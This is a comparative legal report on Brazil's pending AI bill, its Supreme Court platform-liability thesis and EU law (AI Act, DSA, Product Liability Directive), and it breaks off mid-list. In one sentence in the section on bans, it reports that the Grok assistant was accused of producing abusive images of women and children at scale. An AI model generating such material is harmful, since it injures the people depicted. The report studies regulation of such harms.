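# Brazil's AI bill and platform liability rulings compared with European law

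## What is being compared, and where does each law stand?

Brazil and the European Union (EU) are both deciding who is responsible for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems and online platforms. The EU has done this mostly by statute. Its AI Act sets duties for AI systems and models by level of risk, its Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online intermediaries such as social networks, and its revised Product Liability Directive makes producers pay for damage from defective products, including software. In Brazil, the Senate passed a general AI bill on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not voted on it. The Supreme Court made internet platforms liable for more of what their users post in a June 2025 ruling, whose final wording dates from June 2026.

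As of early December 2026, the AI bill is not law and creates no rights or duties. The Chamber may still change any article. Companies that offer AI in Brazil are subject to older statutes, such as the consumer code and the data protection law, and to the Court's ruling where it applies to them.

### The instruments on each side

Bill 2338/2023, the AI bill, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, gives rights to the people they affect and places duties on the companies that develop, distribute and use them. It also has chapters on compensation and copyright. The Senate's text is the only version either house of Congress has approved, so it is the one to compare with European law.

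The second Brazilian instrument, the internet law known as the Marco Civil (Law 12.965/2014), is already in force. Among other things, it governs the liability of an "application provider", its term for a company running an online service. Under Article 19 as Congress wrote it, a provider was liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. Article 21 made an exception for intimate images published without consent, where a notice from the victim was enough in place of a court order. The Supreme Court's ruling narrowed Article 19's protection and set more demanding rules in its place.

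The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) and Digital Services Act (DSA, Regulation 2022/2065) are regulations, so they apply directly in every member state. Each state has to pass its own law to carry out the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), and a victim sues under that national law.

The Brazilian and European rules correspond only in part. Brazil's AI bill covers the same subject as the AI Act and, because it has a chapter on compensation, some of what the Product Liability Directive covers. The DSA protects platforms from liability on certain conditions and imposes duties of care that regulators supervise. Judges wrote Brazil's nearest counterpart to the DSA when deciding lawsuits against platforms.

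### Fault, strict liability and other people's content

Most of the disputes in both systems are about what an injured person has to prove. Suppose a lender's program wrongly rejects a loan applicant, who loses a house purchase as a result. Under fault-based liability, the applicant must show that the lender acted wrongly or carelessly, for instance by never testing the program. Under strict liability, the applicant has to show only the damage and what caused it, however careful the lender was. Some strict liability laws require more proof. Under the Product Liability Directive, for example, the victim must also show that the product was defective.

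A presumption of fault lies between the two. The court presumes that the lender was careless unless the lender proves otherwise. The difference matters a good deal with AI, because the defendant usually holds the records that would reveal carelessness (test results, training data, logs).

Intermediary liability concerns whether someone defamed in a video, for example, can sue the service that hosted it as well as the person who posted it. The answer depends on what the law expects the service to have known and done. A legislature can require a court order first, as the original Article 19 did. It can make a notice or actual knowledge sufficient, which is roughly the European approach, or it can expect the service to prevent some kinds of content without waiting for a complaint. Each successive option shifts more of the burden and risk from victims to platforms, but also gives platforms more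 reason to remove lawful posts.

### What a binding thesis does

Brazil has a civil-law system, in which statutes are the main source of law and past judgments traditionally do not bind later judges. The Supreme Court's thesis on platforms is an exception. When an appeal raises a constitutional question that matters beyond the parties, the Court can recognise its "general repercussion", decide the case and attach a short statement of the rule, called the thesis. The Code of Civil Procedure of 2015 requires other courts to apply the thesis to every pending and future case on the same question. If they do not, a party who has exhausted the ordinary appeals can complain directly to the Supreme Court.

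A thesis does not bind Congress when it legislates. In the platform case, the Court wrote its rules to apply until Congress passes new legislation, so a statute could replace them if it respected the constitutional reasoning behind them. That makes the thesis formally less permanent than the DSA, but for now it has force in every Brazilian court, unlike the AI bill.

### From the jurists' commission to the Senate vote

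The bill began with a commission of jurists that the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed in early 2022 to draft a replacement for several AI bills already before the Senate. The Chamber had passed one of these, Bill 21/2020, in 2021; it was short and consisted largely of principles. The commission delivered its report in December 2022, with a draft law that included stricter rules on compensation than the Senate later adopted. Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

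A temporary Senate committee on AI then worked on the text for more than a year. The committee dates from 15 August 2023, according to the report of its rapporteur, Senator Gomes. (A rapporteur is the member who writes the committee's opinion and usually its revised text.) The bill's official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows how contested the drafting was. Gomes presented four revised opinions between July and December 2024. The committee put off a vote in July. In September it held a hearing on self-regulation, whose speakers included a vice-president of a Washington technology industry council and a lawyer for Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. The version the committee approved on 5 December included 27 amendments in full and parts of more than 50 others.

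Industry did not get all it wanted. The committee had received nearly 200 amendments, and Brasil de Fato (2024) attributed its approval of the bill to an agreement between the party groups. Days earlier, the outlet had reported that the industry confederation, Google and Meta were resisting the bill.

The full Senate voted on 10 December under an urgency procedure. Of the 45 further amendments that senators had tabled, 14 were withdrawn by their author and the Senate rejected the other 31. It approved the committee's text with a change of wording in Article 44. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, later wrongly described the approval as unanimous. The log lists four senators who voted against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The bill passed the required second round the same day without amendments or a further vote.

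The vote also archived seven other bills, including Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber had passed. The Chamber is now considering the text that replaced it.

### How the bill stalled in the Chamber

Under Article 65 of Brazil's constitution, the Chamber reviews the bill the Senate passed. If the Chamber approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it; Congress can override a veto. If the Chamber rejects the bill, it fails. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot write a new text. Any deal on the content therefore needs the support of both houses, preferably before the Chamber votes.

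The bill reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025. On 20 May the Chamber set up a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Brownpipe, a company blog, reported that the committee had ten plenary sessions to deliver its opinion. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the committee's work plan of 27 May, set out a longer schedule, with public hearings from June to September, followed by the writing of the report and the committee's debate and vote.

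Those hearings reopened questions that the Senate had settled. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, followed all twelve meetings for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil. Excluding the first, which dealt only with the work plan, they found that 33.1% of the speakers came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. The mix varied by subject. Two thirds of the speakers at the August meeting on national competitiveness came from business and none from civil society or the universities, while more than half of those at the meeting on governance came from government.

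At the end, speakers still disagreed about basic choices, including how to define AI, how to grade risks, and whether to regulate the underlying models or only the systems that companies build with them. Some wanted a new regulator, while others preferred to strengthen the data protection authority (ANPD) and the telecommunications agency. On copyright, the dispute was whether AI companies should pay for training on protected works or only for commercial use. The study shows that the Senate's answers had not settled these questions, but it cannot predict the Chamber's text because it measures who spoke and on what, not who persuaded the rapporteur.

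Regional and international seminars followed from 10 October. The Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes summarised the 24 November seminar in Fortaleza for the committee in *Informação Técnica*.

### The government's companion bill

On 8 December 2025 the federal government sent Congress a second bill, which would create the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA) (Marques Junior, 2025). The Senate's AI bill already included this system, but a separate bill from the president has a constitutional advantage. Under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that create executive bodies or give them new tasks, and the AI bill came from a senator.

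Under the companion bill, which is not law either, a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence would head the system and approve strategic guidelines. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. Sector regulators would apply the rules in their own fields, while the ANPD would issue binding general rules and supervise areas that no sector regulator covers. There would also be two advisory committees, one of business and civil society and one of scientists. Article 9 would let the sector regulators and the ANPD relax or waive obligations, within the council's guidelines. Marques Junior notes that the proposal changes the AI bill's provisions on the same subject, so Congress has to reconcile the two texts as well as the positions of its two houses.

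### The postponements of 2026

By May 2026, Jornal Empresas e Negócios expected the two bills to come up together. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, then set targets for the special committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of that month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026).

On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote on the AI bill that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Ribeiro, the rapporteur, had not finished his report, that other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and that talks with the Senate were still going on. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) also mentioned the unfinished report. A week later Ribeiro said he would not add tax or other incentives for data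 centres to the bill, and asked the Chamber to give priority to a separate bill on them, according to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026).

By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). For the campaign, companies had to follow the electoral court's AI rules, which did not depend on the bill. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) still described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, now with 37 other proposals attached.

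The bill was still stalled after the elections, according to *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026), an opinion column of 23 November that blames a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. It says the companies want to delay the vote for as long as possible and, if it comes, to remove the bill's substance and leave the hard questions to later regulation. However, the postponements it recounts in detail concern a different bill, on competition in digital markets. Motta's explanation in June, that the report was unfinished and there was no agreement with the Senate, is enough to account for that month's delay. The two explanations are compatible, since lobbying can keep a report unfinished.

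Neither the Senate's October summary nor Leitão's column mentions a published draft by Ribeiro. Until one appears, any claim about what the Chamber will keep or drop is a guess.

The current Chamber's term ends on 31 January 2027. Its internal rules require most pending bills to be archived then, but exempt those from the Senate or the president, so both the AI bill and its companion would survive. The special committee would dissolve, because temporary committees end with the term. A new Chamber would have to form another one or take the bill to the floor by a different route, perhaps with a new rapporteur.

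### Europe's timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The EU has also had delays. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, have applied since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due next, in August 2026.

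The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance fell behind schedule. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, which would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to when the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, which the 2026 changes set. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices or lifts. The dates for general-purpose models did not move, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their providers.

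Developers of large models thus already have legal duties in Europe, while Brazil has only a bill. The difference is much smaller for high-risk systems, whose main duties do not yet apply in either place. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the Product Liability Directive, whose new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date.

| Instrument | What it governs | Legal force in early December 2026 | Key dates |
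|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill (Bill 2338/2023, Brazil) | AI systems and models by risk; compensation; copyright | None; pending in the Chamber | Senate approval 10 December 2024; arrival in the Chamber 17 March 2025 |
| Companion bill (Brazil) | The bodies that would regulate AI | None; pending in Congress | Sent to Congress 8 December 2025 |
| Marco Civil (Law 12.965/2014, Brazil) | Internet use, including liability for users' content | In force, with Article 19 as the Supreme Court now reads it | Enacted 23 April 2014 |
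| Supreme Court thesis (Brazil) | Application providers' liability for users' content | Binding on the other courts | Ruling 26 June 2025; final wording 17 June 2026 |
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689, EU) | AI systems and models by risk | In force; duties start in stages | Bans 2 February 2025; general-purpose models 2 August 2025; high-risk uses 2 December 2027; high-risk AI in regulated products 2 August 2028 |
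| DSA (Regulation 2022/2065, EU) | Duties and liability limits of online intermediaries | In force and fully applicable | Full application 17 February 2024 |
| Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853, EU) | Compensation for damage from defective products, software included | In force; works through national laws | National laws due 9 December 2026; covers products marketed after that date |

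## How does each side decide which AI systems are risky?

Brazil's AI bill and the EU's AI Act both classify AI systems mainly by use. Both ban a few uses, attach heavier duties to a list of "high-risk" uses, and leave most others with light duties or none. The same text-ranking program may carry almost no special duties when it sorts a company's archive but many when it sorts job applicants. The bill and the Act also set separate rules for general-purpose models.

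The company that builds a system is its "developer" in the Brazilian bill and its "provider" in the AI Act. Whoever uses the system, such as an employer or a hospital, is the "deployer".

### Brazil's optional assessment

A company has to work out its system's risk class before it can follow the rules. Under Article 12 of Brazil's bill, a developer, distributor or deployer "may" make a preliminary assessment, a short self-assessment of the system's degree of risk, before the system goes on the market or into use. The article treats this as good practice. A regulator can count it in the company's favor when setting penalties, and the company may get priority in conformity assessment procedures.

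The assessment was originally compulsory. In the 2023 text, which AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) reproduces in English, every provider had to classify its system and keep a record even if it concluded that the system was not high-risk. Gomes turned this duty into a good practice in *Complementação de Voto*, the rapporteur's opinion of 28 November 2024. He also rejected an amendment that would have deleted the assessment, saying it was important for categorising risk.

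CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that guides Brazil's internet policy, called this contradictory in a 2026 technical note. It argued that a law making companies responsible for managing risk cannot sensibly excuse them from assessing it. It proposed a simple compulsory check that would be even lighter for small firms. The Chamber of Deputies' summary of one of its hearings includes a similar proposal, a draft article that would give the regulator two years to publish an official simplified method.

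A system on the high-risk list is high-risk whether or not anyone has assessed it, which limits the damage from making assessments optional. Gomes's draft also let regulators demand an assessment and reclassify a system after hearing the company. But a regulator investigating a complaint may find no document showing why the company thought its system was harmless.

### What each side bans

Article 13 of the bill bans "excessive risk" systems, and Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight groups of practices. Both cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, some forms of social scoring and crime prediction, and live biometric identification in public places, such as face recognition. Only the Brazilian list includes autonomous weapons, but Gomes's draft exempted systems developed and used solely for national defence, which leaves that ban with little effect.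 The AI Act's list includes scraping face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work and in schools, and using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or political opinion. Its ban on social scoring also applies to private companies, while Brazil's applies only to public authorities.

Intent matters more in Brazil's bill than in European law. The bill bans manipulative and exploitative systems, and tools for producing child sexual abuse material, only if that is their "purpose". The European ban on manipulation covers systems with that objective or effect, and the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. Gomes's November draft had banned systems that make child sexual abuse material possible, regardless of their makers' intent. The Senate restored the purpose test for these systems in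 the version it passed twelve days later.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies from a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups, objected that this wording permits tools that generate such material if they weren't built for that purpose. CGI.br gave the example of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, which was accused in January 2026 of producing abusive images of women and children on a large scale. xAI presented Grok as a general assistant, so the ban would probably not cover it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to take measures to curb banned uses of their systems. CGI.br wanted repeated failure to do so, once proved in official proceedings, to be enough for a ban.

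The Brazilian bill contradicts itself on crime prediction. Article 13 bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit crimes. Article 14 lists profiling to predict offences as only high-risk when administrative authorities do it in an investigation. Both CGI.br and the coalition asked the Chamber to remove that overlap. The AI Act separates the two categories by banning predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits and treating other assessments of offending as high-risk.

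The widest gap in practice may be over live face recognition. Brazil's exceptions allow it in criminal inquiries with a judge's prior approval, in searches for victims and missing people, for crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives and carry out warrants. The EU's exceptions for the police cover searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes. The EU's exceptions also require national legislation and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation.

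CGI.br argued that the Brazilian exceptions undo the ban, because a camera can find a missing person or detect a crime in progress only if it is already scanning everyone who passes. It cited the research centre CESeC, which counted 495 active face recognition projects in Brazilian public security, with about 87 million people potentially under surveillance. It also pointed out that the bill does not list the permitted uses as high-risk, whereas the EU's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification. However, Gomes's draft did require an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric identification.

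### The high-risk lists

A system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, if those laws require an outside body to check the product. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. Brazil's bill puts both kinds of system in a single list, in Article 14.

| Field | AI bill, Article 14 | AI Act, Annex III unless noted |
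|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety devices for traffic, water and electricity | Safety components for the same networks, and for gas, heating and digital infrastructure |
| Education | Admissions, decisive assessments, monitoring of students | Admissions, assessment of learning, detection of cheating |
| Work | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, appraisal | The same, and allocation of tasks by behaviour or traits |
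| Essential services | Eligibility for essential public and private services, including welfare | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance |
| Emergencies | Priority of calls to fire and medical services | The same, and triage of emergency patients |
| Courts | Help for judges with facts and law, where liberties or the rule of law are at risk | Help for judges with facts and law |
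| Policing | Searches of large datasets for behaviour patterns; weighing of evidence; profiling | Weighing of evidence, lie detection, risk assessments, profiling |
| Borders | Decisions on entry | Risk checks, visa and asylum claims, identification |
| Biometrics | Emotion recognition | Remote identification, sorting by sensitive traits, emotion recognition, apart from banned uses |
| Health care | Aids to diagnosis and treatment that pose a relevant risk | Mostly through Annex I, as medical devices |
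| Vehicles | Autonomous vehicles in public spaces that pose a relevant risk | Mainly through separate vehicle safety law |
| Elections | No entry | Systems meant to influence votes |

Credit scoring is the most obvious difference. Brazil's list included it in 2023, but Gomes's November 2024 draft did not. A lender's program might still count under "essential" private services, but regulators would have to decide whether credit is essential.

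Both the AI Act and the Brazilian bill exempt some systems that only assist. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The bill exempts intermediate technologies that neither influence nor determine a decision, as well as systems that do narrow procedural tasks. It does not exclude systems that profile people from the exemption, and since the preliminary assessment is optional, a company can use the exemption without writing anything down.

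*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which a provider classifying its own system chooses a method that gives the answer it wants. The paper sees this danger even with the documentation the EU requires. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines prescribe a way to calculate it, and harm to a right such as non-discrimination is hard to quantify. The paper suggests weighing severity first, so that a grave harm is not discounted because it is judged unlikely. Brazil's bill also lets providers choose a convenient method, and it would leave regulators fewer records to check.

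### Who can change the lists

In Brazil, the SIA, the network of regulators that the ANPD would coordinate, could change the list. Article 15 lets the network identify new high-risk uses by criteria such as the potential for material or moral harm, discriminatory bias, how easily the damage can be reversed, and effects on vulnerable groups. Sector regulators would set the details for their own markets after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. Companies would get a transition period, and in Gomes's draft they could also petition the regulators if they disagreed with a classification.

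The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within its eight areas and only if the new use poses a risk at least equal to those already there. Brazil's regulators would have more freedom. Brasil de Fato reported that one push during the Senate drafting aimed to stop them from designating any new high-risk systems. It failed, and Articles 15 and 16, which let them do so, stayed in the bill. But Gomes dropped two criteria. He removed the scale of a system's use on the grounds that most AI systems rely on large volumes of data, which is an odd reason, since the amount of data a system relies on is different from the number of people it affects. Brasil de Fato reported that he removed the other, risk to the "integrity of information", at the opposition's request.

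### Telling people that a machine is involved

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act apply in certain situations, whatever a system's risk class. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Companies that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Official summaries often put systems with these duties in a "limited risk" class, but Gasiola and colleagues do not count it as a separate level, because a high-risk system can have these duties too.

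The bill starts from the people AI affects, and Article 5 gives everyone a right to know that they are interacting with AI, whatever the system's risk. Article 19 requires an identifier in synthetic content, but it is listed among the duties for high-risk systems, and CGI.br reads it as applying only to them. On that reading, the article would not require an ordinary image generator to label its pictures.

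### Impact assessments and conformity assessments

In Brazil, Article 25 requires an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. The developer or deployer that puts the system on the market must analyse its risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that would reduce the harm, and how well those measures work. It must do this before release and throughout the system's life. Gomes's draft also required developers to share the assessment with regulators, who would decide when the public should take part and when a company could do a lighter version. A company that later learned of a serious unexpected risk would have to report it at once.

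Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, checking the system against requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and machinery. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products under Annex I.

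The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 is closer to Brazil's. The deployer describes how and for how long it will use the system, who may be harmed, how people will supervise the system and what it will do if things go wrong, and then notifies the authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers.

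A European regulator can hold a product to a technical checklist, and Brazil's bill has no checklist as detailed. The Brazilian assessment directly covers people's rights in every high-risk field, but how rigorous it is will depend on regulations that nobody can write until the bill becomes law.

### What affected people can demand

The bill sets out the rights of affected people in its second chapter, before the risk classes. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, read the protection of fundamental rights as the bill's main purpose. The bill gives everyone rights to information, privacy and freedom from unlawful discrimination. People affected by high-risk systems also have the right to an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, to contest it and ask for a review, and to human review. In Gomes's draft, affected people could enforce these rights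 before a regulator or in court, alone or collectively.

The 2023 text gave anyone affected by any AI system the right to an explanation within fifteen days, a deadline the company could extend once. People could challenge any decision with significant effects, and a human had to make the final determination where the damage would be hard to reverse or a life was at risk. Gomes's draft limited these rights to high-risk systems, replaced the deadline with a "reasonable" time and excused companies from human oversight where it would take disproportionate effort. Gomes argued that explanation, challenge and review already served the purpose of the right to human determination.

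European law also provides for explanation, contestation and human intervention, but in two separate statutes. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and it covers most kinds of Annex III system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives them the right to contest a decision and obtain human intervention, but only if the decision was made solely by automated means. Brazil's bill has no such condition, so its right to human review would also cover a decision that a manager signed after reading the program's score.

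Brazil's existing data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions but does not require a human to do it. A separate bill on AI consumers would add that requirement. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved the bill, which also includes data deletion rights and audits for algorithmic discrimination, in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

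### How recommendation algorithms left the list

The 2023 bill did not list as high-risk the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, but the Senate committee added them. By the November 2024 draft, the thirteenth high-risk entry covered application providers' systems that curated and recommended content on a large scale and with significant automation, if they aimed to maximise users' time and engagement and could pose relevant risks to free expression, access to information or other rights.

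The entry was removed within days. On 2 December, Senators Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas each filed an amendment to take internet applications off the list, according to the rapporteur's later report, published by Senado Federal. The next day Gomes presented a new opinion that accepted Lucas's amendment and parts of the other two. The bill's log at Senado Federal lists Lucas's amendment under both those accepted in full and those accepted in part. Brasil de Fato's report on Google's and Meta's resistance to the bill does not tie either company to this amendment.

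A second change, Article 77, had a more lasting effect. It leaves the regulation of online content that may affect free expression, including AI for moderation and recommendation, to a specific law. Its wording matches an amendment reproduced in the Pulitzer Center's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*. Otherwise, regulators could have put social media feeds back on the list under Article 15 without going through Congress.

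The amendment's justification relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that allows restrictions on expression only if a law expressly provides for them. The treaty is a reasonable basis for keeping regulators from deciding what people may post, but a weaker one for keeping feeds off a high-risk list that Congress would write. The AI bill would also be a law, and high-risk status requires a company to assess and document its system, but not to remove any post.

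CGI.br asked the Chamber to delete Article 77 and to coordinate any rules with the Marco Civil. Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked for the old entry to be restored. It cited evidence that automated moderation works poorly in some languages, as well as the effects on children and older people. It insisted that governing the AI inside a platform was different from regulating platforms. The senators had reason to doubt that the two would stay separate, because rules on how a feed ranks posts affect which lawful posts people see.

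### A tool that screens CVs

Suppose a retailer buys a program that scores job applications, and its recruiters read only the top fifth. A rejected applicant suspects that the program marks down people from poor neighbourhoods.

Under the AI bill the tool is high-risk, because screening candidates is on the bill's list of high-risk uses and the score influences the result. The applicant could demand an explanation, contest the score and get a human review. The vendor would have to carry out an impact assessment. It is less clear whether the retailer would also have to, because Article 25 refers to a developer or deployer that puts a system "on the market", and the retailer only uses it. The retailer would still have to document the system, test it and correct discriminatory results.

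In the EU, Annex III covers the tool, and Article 6(3) does not exempt it because scoring applicants is profiling. Once the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027, the vendor must complete the conformity assessment and register the product before selling it. The retailer must assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. As an ordinary private company, the retailer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The applicant can ask for an explanation, but has a right to human review only if the decision was solely automated. A low score that prevents anyone from reading the application probably counts as such a decision, especially since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

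If recruiters glanced at every application, a European applicant's right to review could be disputed, but a Brazilian applicant's could not. The European vendor, however, would have had to check its training data for bias before the first application arrived. If the program only converted CVs into a standard format, it would probably be exempt under both sets of rules, but the European vendor would have to document and register that conclusion.

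### A social media feed

A video app that ranks clips to keep people watching might show a teenager more and more videos about extreme dieting. Under the November 2024 draft, the company would probably have needed an impact assessment, and the teenager's family could have asked for an explanation and a review of the recommendations. Under the Senate's text, the feed is not high-risk. The family could argue that the app exploits a vulnerability, which Article 13 bans, but they would have to show that the app's purpose was to exploit it and answer the company's argument that Article 77 leaves feeds to another law.

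The AI Act would not treat the feed as high-risk either. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed listing the recommendation systems of very large social media platforms, but the final text left them out, much as Brazil's did. The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, including those due to age, could apply if the feed materially distorted the teenager's behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The larger difference is that the EU has the DSA, which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks of their recommendation systems. The EU could therefore drop the entry without leaving feeds unregulated, while Brazil had no equivalent statute when its senators removed theirs.

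### Too broad, or too weak?

Senators allied with industry argued that the risk classes are too broad. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed rewriting Article 14 to spare companies an "unnecessary" regulatory cost and to exclude technologies that are not fully AI. Another amendment would have left all classification to sector regulators. A third would have exempted AI systems used in courts under human supervision, but Gomes rejected it because supervisors may trust a machine too much to notice its mistakes.

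Gomes's opinion did make a concession on education, limiting that entry to systems that are decisive for admission or academic progress, and described the result as a move away from the EU's precautionary approach. CGI.br responded differently, saying that a system that is neither high-risk nor generative nor general-purpose would have duties only on information, data protection and non-discrimination, much of which other Brazilian laws already require. The cost to companies is still hard to judge because Article 14 applies "under the terms of regulation", and narrow sector rules could shorten the list considerably.

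Civil society groups say that the Senate weakened the bill, and the texts support this claim on the assessment, credit scoring, feeds and the scope of individual rights. But the Senate also strengthened other parts. The 2023 version had no ban on autonomous weapons, classed the prediction of individual offending as high-risk rather than banning it, and had no entry for emotion recognition.

Gomes defended the lighter duties as a shift from control before release to control afterwards. Control afterwards can work for someone who knows that a program rejected their application and has the right to ask why. It works less well for people who never learn that a program filtered them out. In their case, a regulator would need records that are no longer guaranteed now that the assessment is optional.

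## What must the developers of the most capable models do?

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know everything its customers will build with the model, so rules based on a list of risky uses do not cover the developer well. Separate rules for these models are meant to address this. Both the AI Act and Brazil's AI bill place some duties on developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of models with "systemic risk", but they define that risk differently.

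### Two definitions of systemic risk

Article 4 of the AI bill defines systemic risk as "potential negative adverse effects" of a general-purpose and generative AI system "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Gomes added the definition in November 2024 so that the extra duties would apply to only some general-purpose AI. The wording has not changed since. Batista (2025), in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, quoted it to the Chamber's special committee, and Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, quotes the same words from the version now in Congress.

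The phrase "general-purpose and generative" is ambiguous. An English summary by DataGuidance, a legal information service, treats it as one category, "general-purpose, generative AI systems", which might exclude a program that only makes images. The committee's minutes, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), suggest instead that the phrase covers either kind of system. They record that Gomes accepted an amendment to Article 30 to include generative systems as well as general-purpose ones.

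In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under the AI Act's more detailed definition, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

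Brazil's list contains only fundamental rights, which are one item among several on the European list. Brazil's definition also does not mention scale or the model's capability, so a fairly weak model could qualify if it seriously affected people's rights, and a very strong one would not qualify on strength alone.

The AI Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of business users, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

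Brazil's bill has no threshold and does not require companies to notify anyone. The developer makes the first judgement about its own model.

### What the AI Act requires

Four duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its risk. It must:

- keep technical documentation on the model and its training, and give it to regulators on request;
- give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
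- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible remedies. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, since a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can run it without the developer's safeguards.

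The Act does not specify which tests a company must run, how much risk is acceptable, or how many days "undue delay" allows. A voluntary document fills most of these gaps.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

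A company that signs this chapter commits to writing a safety and security framework, a standing policy that sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it must always examine four risks:

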